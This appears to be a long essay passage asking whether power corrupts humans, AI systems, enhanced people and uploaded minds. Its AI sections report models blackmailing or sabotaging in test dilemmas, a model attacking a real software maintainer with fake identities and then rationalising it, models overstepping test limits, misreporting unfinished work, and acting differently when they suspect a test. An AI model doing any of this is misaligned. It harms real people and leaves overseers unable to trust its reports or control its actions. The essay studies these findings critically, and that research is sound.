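Psychologists have tried to test whether power makes people more selfish or lets them act on motives they already had. In an experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), students sat in a professor's chair or a visitor's chair, then chose how much of a shared job to leave for a partner who was supposedly running late. In the professor's chair, students who generally cared about other people's needs left less for the partner, and those who thought of relationships as exchanges left more.

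DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found something similar. They measured how important being caring, fair and generous was to each person's sense of self, which they called moral identity. Then 102 undergraduates wrote about either an ordinary day or a time when they had felt powerful. Each could take up to 10 points from a pool of 500 shared with others. Taking more improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the students took too much between them, nobody could win. They took roughly the following:

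| | After writing about an ordinary day | After writing about having power |
|---|---|---|
| Weak moral identity | 6.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Strong moral identity | 6.5 points | 5.5 points |

Feeling powerful made one group greedier and the other more restrained. If the two groups were the same size, it made no difference on average, so researchers who ignored character would have found no effect. A survey of working adults by the same researchers had similar results.

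Bendahan and colleagues (2015) gave leaders actual power over how much money they and their followers earned. Leaders could take more for themselves in ways that left the group as a whole with less. In an experiment with 478 participants, they did this more when they had more followers and when they had more options. A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. The more honest ones behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't keep power from corrupting them. Corruption was worst among leaders who had both a lot of power and high natural levels of testosterone.

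This is a problem for the idea that power only lets people act on motives they already had. The leaders may have been greedier all along than the honesty test suggested, but then a test of character given beforehand can't tell us whom to trust with power. I give Bendahan's result more weight than the essay experiment, because deciding what others earn is much closer to real power than remembering a time when one felt powerful.

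Later work has cast doubt on the whole field. Schaerer and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on power and found that many experiments had no neutral group, so a difference between powerful and powerless people could have come from having power or from lacking it. Piff and colleagues (2012) had reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut other people off, but Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated two of their field studies and didn't find the effect. Wu and colleagues (2025) combined several hundred studies of social class, with more than two million participants, and found that higher-class people were very slightly *more* helpful and generous. The correlation was about 0.07, which means class accounted for roughly half a percent of the variation between people. Class isn't the same as power, but the result makes it hard to believe that privilege reliably makes people's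 character worse.

The simplest test of power is the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money with a stranger who has no say. Engel (2011) combined more than a hundred such experiments and found that dictators gave away about 28% on average, while over a third gave nothing. Their generosity depends heavily on the options they have. In a version by List (2007), about seven in ten gave something when they could only give or keep, but about one in ten did when they could also take up to $5 from the other person.

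In all of these experiments, the participants with power controlled a few dollars for an hour or so, under rules that the experimenter enforced. None of them could change the rules, remove the experimenter or stay in charge for life, as some rulers have.

### What carries over to an agent that is not human?

We can learn least from the experiments about non-human agents, because the motives that power freed or corrupted were human. An extraterrestrial or an AI with great power could act on its values more fully, but we would still have to find out what those values were. The widening of human concern also depended on sympathy between similar creatures and on victims who could organise. It might continue in an enhanced human, and perhaps in an AI that had learned human values from its training, but it gives us almost no reason to expect kindness from extraterrestrials.

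If reason led to morality, it would do so for any rational agent, whatever the agent was made of. But the argument depends on several disputed claims, and even if they are all true, the agent might have excellent moral reasons to replace us.

The argument from survival is the strongest because it doesn't assume that the agent is like us. Any species, civilisation or machine that keeps destroying what it depends on will eventually run out of it. This gives us some reason to expect a very old civilisation to limit its own growth, though not to expect it to care about us. It gives us no similar reason to expect restraint from a newly built AI, which hasn't yet had to survive anything.

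## What changes if the powerful agent is an AI?

An extraterrestrial civilisation would reach us with its values already formed, but people make AI systems, which gives us several advantages. Developers choose a system's training data and which behaviour to reward. They can test it before it has any power, and retrain or delete it if they dislike the results. Language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are also trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them far more information about people than Cortés had about the Aztecs.

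Other differences are worse for us. An AI has no body, hunger or children, so it lacks the sympathies that people get from sharing these things, unless training somehow supplies them. It may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Developers can also run thousands of copies of it, all with the same flaws. If a ruler orders soldiers to fire on a crowd, each soldier decides whether to obey, but copies of one AI are likely to decide alike.

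But copying also allows tests that nobody could do on a human. An examiner can stop an AI halfway through a task, change one fact in its notes, and run it a hundred times from that point to see what difference the fact makes.

How much these advantages help depends on whether developers can shape what an AI wants, or only how it behaves while they are watching.

### Two views of training

Developers instill an AI's values through training rather than writing them in line by line. A language model begins as a huge set of random numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, first so that the model gets better at predicting human text, and then so that it produces more of the answers and actions that are rated highly. Nobody fully understands what the finished set of numbers does.

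This process rewards behaviour, and different motives can lead to the same behaviour. One assistant might be honest because it cares about its users, and another because it has learned that examiners catch lies. Both would earn the same reward as long as the examiners caught every lie.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce drives only loosely tied to what it rewarded. They often compare it to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it gave people a taste for sugar and sex rather than a wish for as many descendants as possible. Once technology allowed it, people made artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. An observer of early humans would have had trouble predicting this, because those tastes mostly led to survival and children at the time.

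An AI might similarly come to value a habit that was useful in training, perhaps something like curiosity, for its own sake. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that people may mistake such drives for humane ones. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. It could have many reasons for acting that way, and with some of them it might leave people nothing once it could reshape the world.

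The more hopeful view rests on the human writing that models learn from. To predict what a kind person would say, a model has to learn a good deal about kindness. Later training only has to bring out one of the many characters the model can already imitate, which should be easier than building decent motives from nothing. Developers can also notice and correct a misdirected drive, like the human taste for sweeteners, which evolution could not do. But human writing is also full of con artists and murderous robots, and a model that can play a kind character may be able to stop playing it.

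Both sides can accept that today's models usually behave well. They disagree about whether models will still behave well in situations unlike those in training, and researchers have begun to test this.

### Can developers teach good character?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put older versions of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models into fictional dilemmas. In one of them, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it, and also that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The other dilemmas gave the AI a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers then compared several kinds of extra training:

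| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics | About 3% |
| Conversations in which an AI advised a *person* facing a dilemma | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging, because the advice conversations looked much less like the test than the other examples did and contained only about a tenth as much text. The model seems to have learned something general about ethical choices and applied it to its own case. By contrast, when the researchers trained a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test, its score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not, so a developer who looked only at the test would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

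Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

They think the older models misbehaved because they had little safety training for acting on their own, and so relied on what they had learned about AIs from human writing, including science fiction. In support of this, one model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is slightly worrying for the hopeful view, because it suggests that the good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

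OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar idea. The researchers trained a model further on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, then trained it to reason. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations similar to those described, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference.

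The two results may differ because the later training differed. In the Anthropic experiment, the effect of the documents lasted through further training, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas training in reasoning mostly rewards correct answers. If this explains the difference, good character taught early may last only if later rewards support it, and developers rely heavily on rewards for completing tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods wouldn't stop a model learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

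Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods may become less effective as models grow more capable, though they haven't seen this happen. So developers can clearly influence how a model behaves, but can't yet be confident how far that influence extends.

### Do language models want anything?

If a model's choices were random, it would make little sense to ask about its values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such scores. The method allows for some inconsistency by giving each outcome an average score μ and a spread σ, so that the chance of choosing A over B is

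P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the standard bell-curve function, which turns a gap in scores into a probability. If A's average score is one point higher than B's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' choices fitted this pattern surprisingly well, and that larger models were more consistent. Some models also valued themselves above some humans, which their developers probably didn't intend. This is some evidence that AI systems have preferences of their own rather than merely following instructions. However, the models were choosing between imaginary outcomes, and a model that has to pick one of two options will do so even if it has never acted on such a preference.

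Economic games come a little closer to measuring behaviour. In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues published experiments in which versions of ChatGPT played several games, including the dictator game described earlier. Where the chatbots differed from typical human players, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. But a chatbot can't spend the money it gives away, and its training text includes many descriptions of the game and of what people consider fair. People playing the dictator became much less generous once they could also take money, so generosity in one version of a game may not carry over to another.

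### An attack on people outside the test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the computer-security skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack an unrelated software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

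Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the episode from just before the attack with a simulated internet. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, adding facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four additions, the model would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Even with sixteen additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in three runs out of 25.

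A model could make the right judgement and then act against it, a little like the ethics professor in Dung's example, who gives good advice about cruelty but feels no reluctance to be cruel. This possibility also weakens the evidence from questionnaires and games, since a model's answers about a choice may not predict its actions during a long task.

When Mythos 5 did justify itself, it often claimed that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took the project's instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the idea that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likeliest motive was to finish the task. There is no sign that the model wanted power or wished anyone harm. It behaved more like an indifferent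 agent with a person in its way, except that it also made excuses.

Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had used the methods described in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Those methods may well have shaped Mythos 5 too, in which case they weren't enough.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that offered a similar temptation. Mythos 5 attempted the harmful final step in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1%. Two of these, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never did, apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might have gone ahead.

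These scenarios involved one kind of task, so a 60% attack rate in them doesn't mean a model attacks people in 60% of its ordinary work. Smaller failings do turn up in ordinary work, though. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that play down problems and write reports convincing reviewers that they have done things they haven't. Training that rewards work for *looking* finished would produce this behavior, and people who delegate important decisions to AI would have trouble noticing it.

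### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated scenarios, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better motives or are just better at recognising a test.

Something similar had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of AI models, reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. It was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling those tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models.

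Suspicion of being tested has become very common among AI models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes work in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its behaviour. A model can consider this without acting differently, so Anthropic also looks for internal signs that the suspicion affected what the model did. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), those signs linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

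Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it thought nothing was real, it may have been willing to do things it wouldn't do to real people. But that is limited reassurance, because Mythos 5 also said its victim was simulated when the victim was real.

A rough calculation shows how much suspicion can weaken a good test record. Suppose we begin with even odds that an AI has decent motives. If it does, it passes every test. If it doesn't, it passes every test it recognises and fails half of the rest. If a bad AI can't recognise any tests, seven passes in a row are enough to make us more than 99% confident that this one is decent. But if it recognises 96% of them, it passes 98% overall, and even after a hundred passes in a row our confidence is only

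1 / (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 88%

This is too pessimistic in treating the 96% as certain recognition, and too optimistic in treating the tests as independent, because a hundred similar tests may amount to only a few separate ones. If a bad AI recognises every test, we learn nothing from its passing them, however many we run.

### Good behaviour before an agent has power

Even an AI that never suspected it was being tested could behave well while it was weak and badly once it was strong. A weak agent has selfish reasons to cooperate, as the paperclip maker did when it bought a factory openly because stealing one would get it switched off. Those reasons disappear when nobody can switch it off. While an AI is weak, we should expect good behaviour both from a decent agent and from a patient one that isn't decent, so we learn little from it about which kind we have.

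Even an AI that sincerely wants to help people could be a problem if its idea of helping is slightly wrong. While it can only answer questions and write software, the error may almost never change what it does. If it controlled an economy, it could choose among actions that nobody considered during training, and the same error might lead it to choose very different actions from the ones we would want.

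No one can test this directly either. A real opportunity to seize power is too dangerous to use as a test, and an agent capable of taking over the world would probably be good at spotting a fake one.

Most of the current reassurance about AI comes from what AI systems can't yet do. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or good training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's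 report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

If that is right, the low risk in 2026 is weak evidence about the values of a more powerful AI, because the main source of safety weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its argument that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

### What would be stronger evidence?

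In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers haven't agreed on how to find out whether a more powerful AI would try to weaken or overthrow human control. When a company reports good results on tests of behaviour, outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the model to do well on those tests. Some other kinds of evidence would be more convincing than another good score.

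One way to judge whether an AI can be trusted is to check whether it behaves the same when it is less likely to suspect a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more. A model whose behaviour stayed the same would be more trustworthy, provided the researchers had found the right signals.

Examiners can also test their methods on a model they know to be bad. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers secretly trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings or training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging for examiners with full access, but the researchers had planted the aim, and one that arose by accident in a more capable model could be much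 harder to find.

Records of ordinary use are useful because a model has less reason to think a routine task is a test. They would be more useful if developers let outsiders see every failure, including embarrassing ones, and compare models of increasing ability. In the simulated scenarios, attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, but they became less common in Anthropic's later models. A steady fall in attacks that didn't depend on the models recognising tests would support the hopeful view of training, and a steady rise would be strong evidence against it.

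Developers could also give an AI real responsibility in small, reversible steps, and extend it only when the AI has handled the last step well. An agent's behavior with a little power is better evidence of what it will do with slightly more than of what it will do with total power. This approach requires the AI's abilities to grow slowly enough for people to learn from each step, and it stops working once developers take a step they can't reverse.

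## What changes if it is a modified human or an uploaded mind?

Unlike an AI, a person who became far more powerful than everyone else would start with human motives, among people who had known her for years. The danger is that she changes as she gains power, or that someone copies her a million times.

A human could gain power by modifying her brain or by becoming an uploaded mind. Some brain modifications already exist, but gaining power this way is slow. No human has been uploaded, and uploading would probably be much more disruptive.

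### Altering a living brain

The mildest biological method is to choose among embryos. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using the genetic predictors of the time, would raise the child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Even if better predictors made the gain several times larger, the child would take some twenty years to grow up, so everyone else would have time to anticipate the change.

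Brain implants could work faster, but so far they mostly restore abilities that people have lost. In 2023 two American teams described implants that let women who had lost their speech communicate through a computer at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that healthy people can already get most of what a computer offers through their eyes and fingers, so an implant that made someone powerful would have to do much more than connect her to a machine.

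Doctors can also change what people want, sometimes by accident. Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease in 2010. About 17% of those taking drugs that imitate dopamine had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of those not taking them. Doctors had prescribed the drugs only to treat stiffness and tremor. In another case, a Dutch man with a brain implant for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for Johnny Cash's songs, and the passion faded whenever the implant's batteries ran down.

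Families and doctors can notice such changes, and stopping the treatment often reverses them. Noticing and reversing them would be harder if someone altered her own motives in private and liked the result.

### Would enhanced people respect the rest?

In 2002 the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty banning human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes. They feared these changes would produce a new species that would probably see ordinary people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might foresee this and kill the newcomers first, as in Powell's model.

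This relies heavily on the idea of a species. People have enslaved other humans for thousands of years, and many people are devoted to their dogs. Enhancement would also probably produce people with a range of alterations rather than two separate groups.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar worries that enhanced people might be right to think they matter more than the rest of us. Most of us accept experiments on mice that we would never accept on humans. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013), he argues that if mice matter more than stones and people more than mice, other beings could matter more than people. Such beings might be justified in sacrificing us in an emergency, so he thinks we should avoid creating them.

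Allen Buchanan had argued against such a step in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). On his view, personhood is a threshold. Everyone who can understand reasons and answer for their actions meets it and has the same moral status. A brilliant mathematician has no stronger right to life than the man who cleans her office, and a far more brilliant mind would have no stronger right either. But Buchanan thinks enhanced people might mistreat the unenhanced. They might wrongly believe that they mattered more, or build an economy too complicated for ordinary people to take part in.

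Buchanan's view is about what enhanced people ought to believe, and it fits how most people think about differences in ability. But slave owners kept slaves despite hearing good arguments for equality. A better guide to how enhanced people would behave might be whether they still had unenhanced parents and friends and lived under the same laws as everyone else. The most likely harm from slow biological enhancement is probably that other people gradually lose influence, since giving a few people the power to kill everyone else would take a much larger and faster change.

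### How an agent could lose its values

If Omohundro is right, the enhanced woman would try to protect her present aims. Scott Alexander's 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes how she might lose them anyway. In it, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. He might accept, because he could do a lot of good with the money. But he would then be slightly less bothered by murder when offered a second pill, and he might keep accepting pills until he became a murderer.

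*Value drift* is an unintended change in an agent's values over time or across modifications. It can happen even if the agent never knowingly trades any of its values away. Suppose the woman makes 100 edits to her brain, and each has a 1% chance of destroying her concern for other people as a side effect. The chance that her concern survives them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To have a 90% chance of keeping it, she would need to cut the risk from each edit to about 0.1%. The figures are invented, and the Parkinson's drugs suggest that 1% could be an underestimate for an edit that affects motivation.

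The calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that nothing lost is ever recovered. If she tested herself after every edit and reversed nine out of ten of the harmful ones, she would reduce the risk to 0.1%. But someone who has stopped caring about others may see no reason to reverse the edit, so she would do better to give a friend the power to undo her edits before she makes the first one.

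People's values change when they have children or leave a religion, and many are glad of it, so a change in values is not always a loss. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a forum post about the moral value of "post-humans", raises the concern that modified people would face pressure to become less and less human, and that some of the steps would be irreversible. A commenter replied that a species without love or humour would see no value in them if someone invented them. The reply is a fair warning against treating everything unfamiliar as worthless. But people who live beside a more powerful agent depend on its concern for them, whatever else it gains.

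### What it takes to upload someone

*Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. In principle, engineers could do this without understanding how the brain produces thought, just as a photocopier can reproduce a page in any language.

A model can imitate someone without being an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might write just like her, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, because it would reproduce her brain's internal processes as well as her words.

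Scanning destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or *connectome*.

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten complete wiring diagrams |
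| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete wiring diagrams, including one of a male's brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of the cortex, with corrections still under way |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully corrected |

*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls the male fly's map the largest brain map to date. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing all the neurons in one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Newer methods could be much cheaper, especially if AI takes over the corrections.

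Modelling is the step researchers understand least. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes as the animal learns. Researchers need recordings from living brains to find this out, and nobody has yet recorded every signal from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The last step, running the model, requires powerful computers and a real or simulated body for the brain to control.

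### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) described an "uploaded fly" with 91% behavioural accuracy, built from the wiring diagram of a fly's brain and a very simple model of a neuron. It also acknowledged that the fly couldn't form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned the body, so the team had to work out how to connect the brain to a virtual body. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded that the field needed agreed standards for success.

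When the male fly's neural map came out in September, people used it to make virtual flies that played video games and traded cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at how these flies worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The one that played Beat Saber, a music game, had been overtrained on one song and barely used what it saw.

In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed that a virtual animal can move realistically even with the wrong brain. They connected a worm's neural wiring diagram to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Similarly, an upload that talked and joked like the enhanced woman might not share her concern for other people.

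*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical 2026 post, explains how an upload could differ from the original person. Antidepressants, poor sleep and small genetic differences all affect how people learn or feel, so a model with slightly wrong rules for learning might produce someone recognisable but with a changed personality. The post suggests an upload could even be "effectively drunk or insane". An upload starts with the person's values only if the copy is very good, and the original person is no longer alive to confirm that it is.

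### How fast and how many?

An upload that ran at 1,000 times human speed would live through a year in under nine hours, and could spend a decade planning in under four days. Hanson expects this to be a typical speed, but the sceptical post estimates that the first uploads would run at most about five times human speed, so a year would take 73 days. The computer would have to update the whole brain every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and at very high speeds its chips couldn't exchange signals quickly enough. In 2024 a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons ran at about 1/120 of real speed, so one simulated day took four months.

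The post also estimates that each upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At that rate, all the AI chips it expects to exist at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 uploads. The estimates are rough, and computing may become much cheaper, but they make it hard to believe that the first upload could quickly take over the world by copying itself.

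An uploaded mind would probably also face stronger rivals. Max Schons, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report, has guessed that the first human emulation might come in the late 2040s, give or take several decades. The sceptical post's forecast is that AI will match humans well before then. Such AI would speed up the research, but growing neurons for experiments, scanning mice and then scanning a human would still take at least six months and probably more than a year.

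### Copies that act as one

The ability to copy uploads could matter more than their speed. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members willingly die for the group's shared aims, as bees do for a hive.

Uploads would have large economic advantages. A company could save an upload when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy from that moment for every short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. It could also teach a thousand copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. An upload that feared deletion would resist this, but one that considered every copy to be itself might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine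 destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

Deletion would also prevent value drift. An examiner could test one saved upload thoroughly, copy it a billion times, and replace each copy with a fresh one before experience could change it. Someone could use the same method to staff an army or a police force whose members all had the same loyalties.

Shulman gives an example of how this could lead to war. Suppose a country can destroy its rival by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own inhabitants. Ordinary people would be horrified by a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies as soon as it had new hardware, so it might find them acceptable. By Fearon's reasoning, it would lose less from war and so have less reason to offer its rival a good deal.

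But trusted copies might also solve the commitment problem. Two countries that suspected each other of building forbidden weapons could send in joint inspection teams with copies loyal to each side. If the teams were reset to their saved state after every inspection, they couldn't carry military secrets home. Shulman thinks people might do best to choose and test the first uploads very carefully, so that any superorganisms that followed had benevolent aims.

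Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values are hard to maintain, and that nations rarely manage it even though teams often do. Copies that worked as surgeons and as engineers would adapt to different jobs, and people might not know how to merge what they had learned into one mind. If a company kept returning them to the same saved state, it would lose much of that learning. Hanson thinks contracts could provide most of the same benefits, since an upload could agree before copying itself that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

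Hanson's argument is convincing for ordinary business, where a company that never learned would lose to one that did. It is less convincing for a coup, because an army of identical loyal copies wouldn't need to innovate for long if it could seize control in a week.

### Would it be safer sooner?

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the risk depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. They think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. That fits Powell's result about sudden shifts in power. By this argument, the risk has grown since 2014, because computers have become much faster and nobody has a working model of a human brain.

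They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more uploads at the start. Hanson warns that if fast computers and good scans already existed and only the models of neurons were missing, a breakthrough in the models could take everyone by surprise.

Much would depend on computer security. If owners could protect their machines, uploads would have to pay for their hardware, and people could limit the number of copies. If uploads could easily steal computing time, they could multiply on other people's machines. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and open software, but warn that openness could make things worse if computers can't be made secure.

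### Living beside the uploads

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) applies standard economics to a world full of cheap emulations, or "ems". Hanson assumes that ems arrive when other AI is less than halfway to human ability. That now looks unlikely, but much of his reasoning would apply to any worker that companies can copy.

Suppose an uploaded mind earns $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Its owner can profit by copying it, and will keep making copies until wages fall close to the cost of the hardware. Hanson thinks copies of 1,000 people would be enough to push nearly all wages to within about four times that cost. In this example, wages would be at most about $4 an hour, so a human who needs $10 an hour to live couldn't compete.

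People would have to live on what they owned. The economy might double every few weeks, so even modest savings could make someone rich. Suppose in one year the economy doubles twelve times and human wealth doubles nine times. People are 512 times richer, but the economy is 4,096 times larger, so their share of it has fallen to an eighth of what it was.

Hanson compares humans in this world to today's retired people, "who we rarely kill or steal from". But workers have reasons to protect retirees, who vote, are often the workers' parents, and are what the workers will become. Ems would have a version of the last reason, since Hanson expects old ems to retire to slow, cheap hardware. A law that protected their savings might protect ours too. However, ems could write a law that left humans out, as the robots could in his earlier essay.

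Hanson guesses that this era might end after a year or two, but a typical em, running at 1,000 times human speed, would experience that as one or two thousand years. The law would have to last that whole time, and few human legal systems have lasted so long. Humans would also have little influence over the law. Giving every copy one vote would reward whoever made the most copies, so Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. If the weights were proportional to speed, a typical em would have 1,000 votes for each human's one.

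### Which minds would multiply?

Even if every upload began as a faithful copy of a decent person, the population might not stay decent, because some would be copied more than others. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive groups of copies, and the typical em to be a workaholic. In a post on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, who serve their bosses without complaint and have hardly any personal life. Such copies might be less inclined to seize power for themselves, but they would be very well suited to helping an employer seize it.

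In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that competition among uploads could eventually remove humour, play and even conscious experience, if minds without them worked more efficiently. A small advantage in growth would be enough for the more efficient minds to take over. Suppose 1% of uploads do nothing but work and double their numbers every month, while the other 99% spend some of their earnings on friends and music and grow by only 80% a month. After 44 months the two groups are about equal, and after 88 months the uploads that only work make up about 99% of the population. No upload's values have changed, so protecting each mind from value drift wouldn't have prevented this.

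Carlsmith takes up this worry in his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" He is sure that human workers will eventually be uncompetitive, but human values don't have to be. A parent can hire a guard to protect her children without being good at fighting herself. Similarly, an agent with good values could gather resources as ruthlessly as one that wanted paperclips, and only at the end use them for something better.

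He then asks when this would fail. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less, so they have a reason to reach an agreement. But suppose some agents, which he calls "locusts", only want to grow and consume as fast as possible. If burning a galaxy got them to the next one slightly sooner, they would burn it, while an agent that wanted to use the galaxy would fall behind. A locust has no reason to agree to slow down, because it enjoys the race. Agents that care about other people also have to protect the weak, and agents that don't mind value drift avoid the effort of preventing it. For example, the enhanced woman might spend a month checking each edit, while a careless rival made ten edits in the same time.

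People could ban creating locusts, or limit how fast anyone grows. This would take a lot of control, which could turn into tyranny or leave the world unable to change. Shulman's loyal copies could enforce such limits, but could also make a tyranny permanent. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need substantial limits on competition. One reader thought he was too worried, and put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80%. If it does, slower civilisations could keep what they had.

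Selection of this kind needs many competitors and enough time, so it is a bigger danger with a large population of uploads than with one enhanced woman. It also applies to AI systems, since companies copy the ones that earn the most.

### The three routes compared

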